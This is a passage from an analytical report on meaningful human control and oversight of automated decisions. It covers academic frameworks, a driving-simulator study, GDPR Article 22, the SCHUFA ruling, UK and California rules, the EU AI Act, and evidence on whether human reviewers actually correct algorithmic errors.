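People should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Responsibility, authority and ability have no common unit, so this rule is easiest to apply task by task.

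Suppose the employer puts a manager, Ruth, in charge of hiring and tells her she will answer for any discrimination. She sets the pass score and makes the final choice among the candidates on the list, but she cannot change how the software scores people or bring back anyone it has rejected.

Ruth's position breaks both parts of the rule. She has authority over the pass score but cannot set it sensibly, because she does not know what a score of 70 means or what kind of candidate a lower pass score would let through. She is also responsible for unfair rejections that she has no authority to reverse. If a rejected candidate sues, Ruth is in a "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for a decision she had little control over.

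The employer could fix this by increasing her ability, giving her explanations of the scores and time to watch some of the rejected interviews. It could give her the authority to reverse rejections and suspend the software, or move responsibility for the scoring to the people who chose and built it. The rule does not determine which of these is best. It would even allow the employer to make nobody responsible for anything, since zero responsibility never exceeds anyone's authority. The rule protects people from unfair blame but does not close a responsibility gap.

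A later sentence in the paper reverses the first part, so that authority should not be smaller than ability. This is presumably a slip, because a manager with full authority and no ability would then meet the requirement, whereas Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues criticise managers who "merely sign off" on the software's recommendations.

To test for this property, an assessor would list what each person is responsible for, then check whether they can see the relevant information, how much time they have and what they can change. Any task that someone is responsible for but has no power over counts as a failure. The property helps tracing because the responsible person is able to understand and act. It also helps tracking because someone with real power can correct the system when it stops responding to the right reasons.

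### Links to people who know they are responsible

Under the last property, people who make a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. An investigator should also be able to readily trace any result back to the human decisions that led to it.

This property supports tracing, but it requires more than the original condition, which a single person could satisfy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want everyone who makes morally significant decisions about a system's design or use to demonstrate a moral understanding of its effects, and organisations to record those decisions. They accept that this is stricter, but argue that otherwise nobody could check whether the tracing condition is met.

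An assessor might pick one rejected candidate and ask the employer to reconstruct what happened, including who decided to train the software on current employees, who treated those employees' annual reviews as a measure of merit, and who chose the pass score. The employer fails the backward test if it cannot name these people or cannot tell which of their decisions caused the rejection, which it probably can't do without an explanation of the candidate's score. It fails the forward test if the person who set the pass score saw it as a way to get a list of convenient length.

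Tracing a result to a responsible person is harder in large projects, because many people and interacting technologies contribute to it. Good records help, but a name in a log is, by itself, little evidence that the person exercised meaningful control. Cigna presumably knows which doctor signed each denial, but if the former employees are right, that doctor never judged the claim.

The hiring system does badly on all four properties. The most useful single fix may be an explanation, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest, that connects what a candidate did in the interview with what competence means in that job. It would expose disagreements about competence, help Ruth set a threshold and help an investigator reconstruct a rejection, but it would not give Ruth the authority to reverse one.

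### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person who oversees the system. They assume that this person is there mainly to reduce risk, and ask what he or she would need in order to succeed. A reviewer is effective, on their account, if and only if he or she has four things:

- **Causal power**: the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does an override that everyone else ignores by default.
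- **Epistemic access**: the reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. This need not include everything about how the system works.
- **Self-control**: the reviewer can decide on any available action and carry it out. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack self-control, and so may anyone whose job is so dull that a normal person could not keep paying attention.
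- **Fitting intentions**: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. A reviewer is therefore effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for missing an error because they had no time or no information, an organisation that kept them mainly for reassurance cannot claim that they were an effective safeguard.

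An overseer can fail the intentions condition without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict, and the manager may neglect the one that nobody measures.

Rules meant to make reviewers careful can have the opposite effect. A reviewer who must file a report after every override has a reason to let doubtful outputs through. The British eye-scan procedure that Liu and Xu describe avoids this, at least in principle, by requiring the specialist to give a reason whether they accept or reject the software's suggestion.

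They also suggest, less convincingly, that software could pick out the cases that need review, for example by setting aside job applicants whose evaluations were obviously fair. This would give the reviewer more time for each remaining case. But the reviewer would then depend on a second piece of software to decide what counts as obviously fair, and could notice its mistakes only by also receiving a random sample of the cases it had set aside.

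### How the two lists compare

Both lists rule out a reviewer who is present but powerless or uninformed. They differ in what else they cover.

| What an assessor might ask | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone change the result? | Yes: authority, with the ability to use it | Yes: causal power |
| Do they know enough? | Yes: ability and compatible representations | Yes: epistemic access |
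| Can they pay attention and act on a decision? | Only as part of ability | Yes: self-control |
| Do they want to prevent harm? | No, though they must be aware of their responsibility | Yes: fitting intentions |
| Has anyone stated where the system ought to work? | Yes: moral operational design domain | No |
| Does the machine represent people and the task well enough? | Yes: compatible representations | No |
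| Can an outsider find out who decided what? | Yes: explicit links | No |

Most of the differences arise because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues assess a whole system, including its designers, managers and records, while Sterz and colleagues assess one person. A hospital could give an excellent doctor every power needed to correct its software and still keep no record of who chose the software or why. The doctor would be effective, but a patient harmed on another ward might never find out who was responsible.

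A deeper disagreement is over whether meaningful control requires good intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person may have all the power and knowledge the job requires, and the university may have logged every override. Sterz and colleagues would still call the oversight ineffective, whereas Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues agree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends.

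The university knows whom to blame, but its applicants are no better protected. An assessor who cares about fairness as well as responsibility also needs the intentions condition, although it is the hardest to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to prevent bad intentions, but suggests that more motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

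Sterz and colleagues treat their conditions as sufficient as well as necessary, which is a stronger claim than Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make. The claim is hard to refute because the definitions require "sufficient" power and "sufficient" knowledge, so whenever a well-meaning reviewer fails to prevent harm, one can say that some ingredient was insufficient. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings need different amounts, but it makes the conditions more useful for finding out why a reviewer failed than for predicting whether one will succeed.

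### Mapping everyone with control

Neither list gives a procedure for finding everyone an assessor should examine. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a map for this purpose. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, reviewed work on weapons, automated driving, healthcare and related ideas such as certification, and drew nine principles from it. The principles include tracking and tracing, attention to the whole system, involvement of the people it affects, clear roles for person and machine, and a backup in case control fails.

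The machine and its user are at the centre of Calvert's map, with any remote supervisor close by. Around them are the designers, the manufacturers, the people who train users and the physical surroundings. Regulators, government and society are furthest out. This order follows Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale, but Calvert adds how each party can change the system over time. He calls it proximal updating when users and some machines learn from experience, and distal updating when a change is made deliberately from outside, such as a software update, a training course or a new law. An assessor follows the chain from each party to the machine and asks what that party knows and can change.

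The map shows that a connection is missing in the hiring case. The company will eventually learn whether the people it hired are any good, but it will learn nothing about the people it rejected. Rejected candidates get neither a score nor an explanation, so they have no good way to tell the company that something is wrong. Any updating will therefore be based on good and bad hires, without accounting for good candidates the software rejected.

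Calvert suggests adapting the map to a particular field in three steps. An organisation works out the field's legal and ethical constraints, decides where people must step in and how to handle known risks, and then checks the result with those concerned. For diagnostic software, a hospital would decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible. It would require doctors to approve each diagnosis before treatment, and have the software alert them when its confidence was low. It would then ask doctors, regulators and patients' groups to comment on the plan.

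This shows the hospital where to place people but not whether they will have any control there. A doctor who approved fifty diagnoses in ten seconds would fit the plan, so the hospital would still have to examine the approval step using conditions like those of Sterz and colleagues. Calvert presents the framework as guidance that each field must fill in, and says that research on how to assess the degree of control is ongoing.

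### Measuring control in a driving simulator

Much of that research concerns cars. Calvert and others have proposed a way to score how well each person involved with an automated car meets the tracing condition. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users in a 2025 study. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), their method identifies breakdowns in control, such as gaps between what drivers expect and what the car does, but does not produce a score.

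*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) compared what drivers felt with what they did. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and mostly students and researchers at Delft, used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-way country road. The drivers could only steer, and had to overtake slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

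Each driver made one trip by hand and eight with automated steering. In half of the automated trips, driver and software turned the wheel together, each sensing the other's force ("haptic shared control"). In the other half, the software steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and gradually resumed after the driver let go ("traded control"). On every automated trip, the software at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver stepped in. The drivers knew the software might make such mistakes, but not when.

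After each automated trip, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on the properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: that they had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions, that they understood the car, that they and the car were working together, and that they felt responsible. The other two concerned safety and trust. The simulator recorded, among other measures, how soon drivers reacted to the failure, how hard they turned the wheel, how much they and the software pushed against each other, and how close they came to a collision.

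Drivers who shared the steering reacted sooner, used less force and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction times was large, about 1.3 standard deviations, but George and colleagues detected reactions differently in the two modes, so the method may explain some of this gap. Drivers also seemed to feel more in control when they shared the steering, although this comparison was exploratory.

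The links between feelings and behaviour were much weaker. George and colleagues had predicted fifteen, but the data supported only one. The more the driver and software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Another link was statistically significant but the opposite of what they had predicted, as drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control.

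One possible explanation is that people who feel in control become complacent. George and colleagues doubt this because shared steering produced both faster reactions and a greater sense of control. But their analysis had already adjusted for the steering mode, so shared steering may make everyone react faster while, within each mode, drivers who feel more in control react later. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger turn of the wheel, which feels more like control.

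The finding may also be a fluke. Its p-value was 0.014, and if none of the fifteen links were real, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one result that strong, assuming the tests were independent. For the link with opposing forces, the equivalent chance is under 2%. With only 24 drivers, the experiment could have missed real links. George and colleagues present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of a method.

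The method leaves out much of what the four properties cover. It has no question about the moral operational design domain, because both steering modes had the same one. It measures whether drivers felt responsible, but not whether an investigator could trace a crash back to the people who caused it. It also leaves out designers and regulators. It is far from the objective measure of control that Shneiderman wanted, but few other experiments have tried to measure these properties.

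### Is feeling in control evidence of control?

George and colleagues warn that drivers may feel in control when they have little real ability or authority. In their own experiment, the software followed a route fixed in advance and could not adapt to anyone's intentions, yet drivers' ratings of how understood they felt varied with how the wheel behaved. A manufacturer could presumably raise these ratings by softening the steering, without making the car more responsive to what the driver wants.

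Feelings of responsibility may be just as easy to produce. Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, and George and colleagues think telling them about their role was enough to make them accept it, even where the system's limits may have kept them from fulfilling it. An employer could probably make Ruth feel responsible in the same way, by giving her a firm job description.

However, people can notice at least some real losses of control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and felt that they had less to do with the drone's crash. The results may differ because the drone experiment removed a choice altogether, while the drivers always had a working wheel.

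A complaint about lacking control is probably better evidence than a good rating, because the person complaining can usually say what is missing and an assessor can check it. A good rating may come from someone who has never needed to use the control and so hasn't discovered, for example, that the stop button is broken. Complaints still need checking, since the drivers who reacted fastest tended to feel less in control.

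One part of the criteria concerns what people think. The forward link in the property of explicit links requires people to know that they are responsible, and the obvious way to find out whether they do is to ask them. For ability and authority, factual questions are more useful than ratings because an assessor can verify the answer to a question such as "Can you open the rejected candidate's interview?"

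The assessor can also reproduce the simulator's silent failure. A company could secretly add interviews recorded by actors to its hiring system, make the software score some excellent ones too low, and see whether anyone caught the errors. Ruth would catch none, however conscientious she was and however much in control she felt, because the software would never put those interviews on her list.

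## Legal tests of human involvement

Researchers can treat control as a matter of degree, but a court usually has to decide whether a rule applies to a decision. Under European data protection law, that depends on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred court decisions that assess someone's behaviour from resting solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended the principle to other kinds of decision.

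### Article 22 of the GDPR

The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to have certain decisions about them made by automated processing alone, which can include profiling. The right covers decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and rejecting their online credit application affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means automatically using someone's data to evaluate them, for instance to predict how well they will work or whether they will repay a loan.

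An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

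*Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report on human review in British public bodies, explains that a human can therefore matter at two points. A person involved before the decision can take it outside the article, while a person who looks at it after a complaint only provides a safeguard. This gives organisations an incentive to add a person to the process before the decision and claim that the article does not apply.

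In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For oversight to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

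A European insurer that worked the way Cigna's former employees describe would have trouble meeting this guidance. Its doctors might have the competence and the formal authority, but they would not have considered the patient's record. However, the guidelines are not binding law, and they set no minimum review time or disagreement rate.

### SCHUFA and the score that others rely on

A different problem arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused an applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and claimed the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and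 that its customers made the decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, OQ could have been left without protection against either company. The lender made the decision without knowing how the score worked, while SCHUFA, which did know, denied making one. The Court thought this would leave a gap in legal protection and a way to avoid Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

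The Court also settled an older dispute about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to claim. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

The SCHUFA judgment does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. Suppose a bank employee reads every application carefully but gives the score far more weight than anything else. The employee's involvement may be meaningful under the regulators' guidance, yet the bank still draws strongly on the score. On a broad reading of the judgment, the credit agency is making automated decisions even though a competent person reviews each application. On a narrow reading, the ruling covers only lenders who follow low scores almost automatically, as the German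 court had described. The narrow reading is closer to the facts of the case, but the Court's concern about gaps in protection favours the broad one.

Applicants can now learn more about such scores. In February 2025, the Court held in case C-203/22 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation can no longer simply refuse by claiming a trade secret, but must submit that claim to a regulator or court. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information.

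### Has the EU changed the rule?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a bank that could easily employ loan officers may struggle to show that automation is necessary.

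The proposal does not appear to have become law. Rijo's guide, from October 2026, still lists the three exceptions in their existing form and describes the prohibition as a reading that the Commission "later tried to change". The same Commission package included an amendment to the AI Act, which entered into force in July 2026 but did not change Article 22.

### Two newer definitions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took full effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most decisions that have significant effects, provided that they tell the people affected, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits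 remain for sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the shift, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail in its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, which lists five things that a reviewer should do or have for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

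The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed in May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is due later. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* does not expect it to take effect before 2027.

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), California's rules apply to businesses' decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains its three conditions for human involvement in its *Final Statement of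 Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

| | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | No meaningful human involvement in taking the decision | The business uses the output to make the decision without human involvement |
| Knowledge | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks (draft guidance) | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
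| Material to review | The relevant data and factors behind the decision (draft guidance) | The output and any other relevant information |
| Power | Discretion and authority to alter the decision, and an ability to influence the outcome (draft guidance) | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect (draft guidance) | No separate condition |
| Profiling | The Act requires people to consider how far the decision relies on it | No separate condition |
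| Who can revise the test | A minister, by regulations that Parliament approves | The agency, by making new rules |

The two lists are similar, but California's three conditions are part of a binding regulation, whereas most of the British detail is in guidance that the regulator could still change. The British reviewer also needs to know more. Someone who knows that a score below 600 means "high risk" may be able to interpret and use the score, as California requires, without knowing when it tends to be wrong.

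According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, an earlier draft of California's rule also covered scores that a human reviewer used as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. That draft would have covered many of the reviewers whom the final rule exempts, bringing its effect closer to that of SCHUFA. California's agency says it narrowed the definition in response to public comments, to simplify compliance and to bring it closer to laws elsewhere. It also removed insurance from the list of significant decisions, so software like Cigna's, which deals with payment after treatment, may well fall outside the rules.

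The British approach also has a gap. The ICO says that software makes no decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. It also says that designing a system does not count as human involvement. An insurer's list of acceptable tests for each diagnosis could fit either description. The insurer would say that a person set the rule, while a patient would say that nobody considered whether it suited their case. The patient has the better argument if the software evaluates personal information, and comparing someone's diagnosis with their treatment looks more like an evaluation than checking a card's type does.

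British law also has a much weaker test, which applies to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Even a doctor who signs denials in unread batches has that opportunity. For everyone else, human involvement must be "meaningful", although many organisations may not have noticed. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, apparently without realising it.

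### What an overseer must be able to do

The tests so far classify a decision after asking what a person did. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, instead sets requirements for the system. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that select job applicants, assess people's credit or help authorities decide who receives public benefits. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

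- understand its relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

The developer can build these measures into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

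These requirements cover most of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues think a reviewer needs. The provision on automation bias is weaker, because an overseer can know about the bias and still show it late in a long shift. Article 14 sets no maximum workload and does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes, although a court might consider both when it decides whether oversight is effective.

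Article 14 of the AI Act also does not generally require a person to approve each output. A human on the loop, who watches the system and can stop it, may be enough. Under the GDPR, however, most decisions made this way would probably still count as solely automated, because nobody considered them before they took effect. An organisation can therefore meet the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and still need an exception under the GDPR.

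These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until they apply, Article 22 is more important than these duties for people who dispute a decision.

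### Review as an exemption from disclosure

Human review has a different legal effect when the output is a text. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes text to inform the public "on matters of public interest" must disclose if AI generated or altered it. The duty does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility for the publication". Uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime are also exempt.

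A publisher is exempt from disclosure only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone accepts editorial responsibility for it. Because the wording joins review and control with "or", a publisher seems to need only one of them. This report defines editorial control as the power to choose, change, withhold and withdraw a text, and a reviewer could check a text without having any of those powers.

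The exemption in Article 50 is also less detailed than the other tests. It does not specify what the reviewer must know, how long the review should take or whether the reviewer must check facts. The responsible party can be a company, so the publisher need not name an individual. Readers of an unlabelled article can therefore infer that a person or company should answer for it, but not that an expert has checked it. A court might demand more by adopting the definition of editorial responsibility in EU broadcasting law, which requires effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes.

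The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement of the high-risk rules did not cover it. The Commission has organised work on a voluntary code of practice for labelling AI-generated content. The first draft, from December 2025, would have publishers who rely on the exemption document their review procedures and identify who is editorially responsible. Without such records, a regulator who suspected that nobody had read a text would have little evidence beyond the publisher's word.

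### An official who approves 98 scores in 100

Suppose Nadia works in a public benefits office where software scores each application and recommends whether to pay the benefit. She follows 98% of the recommendations. That rate is a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough to determine whether her involvement is meaningful.

One reason is that it combines recommendations to pay with recommendations to refuse. If the software recommends paying 90 applicants and refusing ten, and Nadia's two disagreements both reverse refusals, she has overturned a fifth of the refusals. If both disagreements turn payments into refusals, she has accepted every refusal the software recommended. The second pattern is much closer to SCHUFA, where low scores almost always led to refusal.

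The rate also depends on how good the software is. If a careful audit of the 100 cases finds only the two mistakes that Nadia corrected, her record is perfect. If it finds ten, she missed at least eight. Her employer would have to explain so many misses, but her involvement could still count as meaningful in law, since a competent official can consider a file properly and still get it wrong.

The British regulator came close to addressing Nadia's case in 2019, when the UK still applied the original Article 22. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters most, because it lets Nadia agree as often as the evidence warrants, as long as there is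 some trace that she looked at it.

| Test | Evidence that would decide the case | Consequence if the test applies or Nadia's review falls short |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether she opened the files, had time to read them and could change the result without needing permission | The office needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify the decision |
| SCHUFA, if another company supplies the score | How often a bad score leads to refusal, and how much weight she gives to other facts | The supplier is making automated decisions too |
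| UK Act and draft guidance | Her training, and records that she reviewed each case before the applicant received the decision | The office must provide the safeguards, and may need a further legal basis if it uses health data |
| California's rules, if she worked for a private lender | Whether she can interpret the score, reviewed other relevant information and had authority to depart from it | The rules apply, including those on notice, access and opting out |
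| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | What the system shows her about its limits, and whether the override and stop functions work | The developer may be in breach, even if her decisions were correct |

Article 50 would matter only if Nadia approved texts for publication. If she passed 98 of every 100 AI-written articles unchanged, the publisher could still use the exemption, because a reviewer can review a text without changing it. The evidence would be a record that she read each article before publication, and proof that somebody held editorial responsibility.

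The office's computer logs would probably be the most useful evidence about the benefits decisions. They could show that Nadia opened every file and spent twelve minutes on the refusals, or that she approved sixty in a minute. Logs cannot show what she was thinking, so a court might also hear from her about what happened when she disagreed. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers need to be confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system. If Nadia's manager had questioned each of her two disagreements and praised her speed on the other 98 cases, her formal authority to change a decision would count for much less.

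## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

A reviewer can pass every legal test and still make decisions worse, because people sometimes overrule a machine that was right. For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula gives the balance. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors but spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. The final error rate is:

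*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second covers the errors that the reviewer adds.

A system that gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong makes 50 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of these fixes 20 and leaves 30. If the same reviewer wrongly overrules the system in 3% of the 950 cases it got right, that adds 28.5 errors on average. The total is then 58.5, which is more than if nobody had checked the decisions. If the reviewer wrongly overrules only 1% of the correct decisions, the total falls to 39.5, which is fewer than without review.

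| System's error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*d*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 50 | 58.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 50 | 39.5 |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 10 | 15.9 |
| 30% | 40% | 3% | 300 | 201 |

A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs reduces the total number of errors if the system is wrong 5% of the time, but increases it if the system is wrong 1% of the time. A company that improves its software without changing the review may therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one.

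In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. When the reviewer wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs, only 20 of 48.5 overrides are right, or about 41%. So an organisation should not simply tell its reviewers to disagree more often, because overriding a random 2% of this system's outputs would raise its error rate from 5% to 6.8%.

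These totals assume that all errors are equally harmful, which is often false. Refusing an urgent operation is much worse than paying for an unnecessary scan. The reviewer who fixes 20 errors and adds 28.5 still reduces total harm if the errors they fix are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the ones they add.

To estimate *d* and *f*, an organisation needs to know the right answers for at least a sample of cases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, want organisations to measure how well a human check corrects errors, testing it in the arrangement where it will be used. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a control that needs testing.

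### Experiments on people and AI together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a human in the loop does.

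Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. By this measure, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Combining people with the AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

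One of the experiments used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so for the joint score to be lower than the AI's, people must have overruled correct answers more often than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This hypothesis is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

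The comparison with the better performer is also a little harsh, because the better of two noisy measurements tends to overstate true performance. Many participants were students or online workers with nothing at stake.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better performer by 0.35. Some of the numbers may be wrong, because the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Still, the results agree in direction with those of the earlier analysis, which used a largely separate set of experiments.

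Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, include a measurement of the AI working alone. An organisation can use the others to decide whether to give its staff AI, but not whether to keep a person checking the AI.

Both analyses also suggest dividing the work between people and AI instead of having a person decide the whole case again. In the 2026 data, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis included only three such experiments, and the finding is tentative in both because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, a doctor would plausibly add more by supplying a fact the software lacks than by second-guessing a calculation.

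### Officials who overrule algorithms

Governments have relied on human review with little of this evidence. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, policies and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen relied on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection intended by any of these policies.

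His examples include both too much trust in the machine and too little. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition thought the matches were correct three times as often as they were, so they missed many errors. American judges, by contrast, have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also tended to be harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

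The judges' overrides are harder to classify than the police errors, because a risk score covers only part of what a judge has to consider, and a judge who departs from it has not necessarily made a mistake. The racial difference, however, is hard to justify this way. Green adds that people cannot easily balance a score against everything else, because seeing it makes them give more weight to risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

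One reason checking is so hard is that organisations usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green points out that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

### Faulty scores at a child welfare hotline

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a fault in the software used to screen child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

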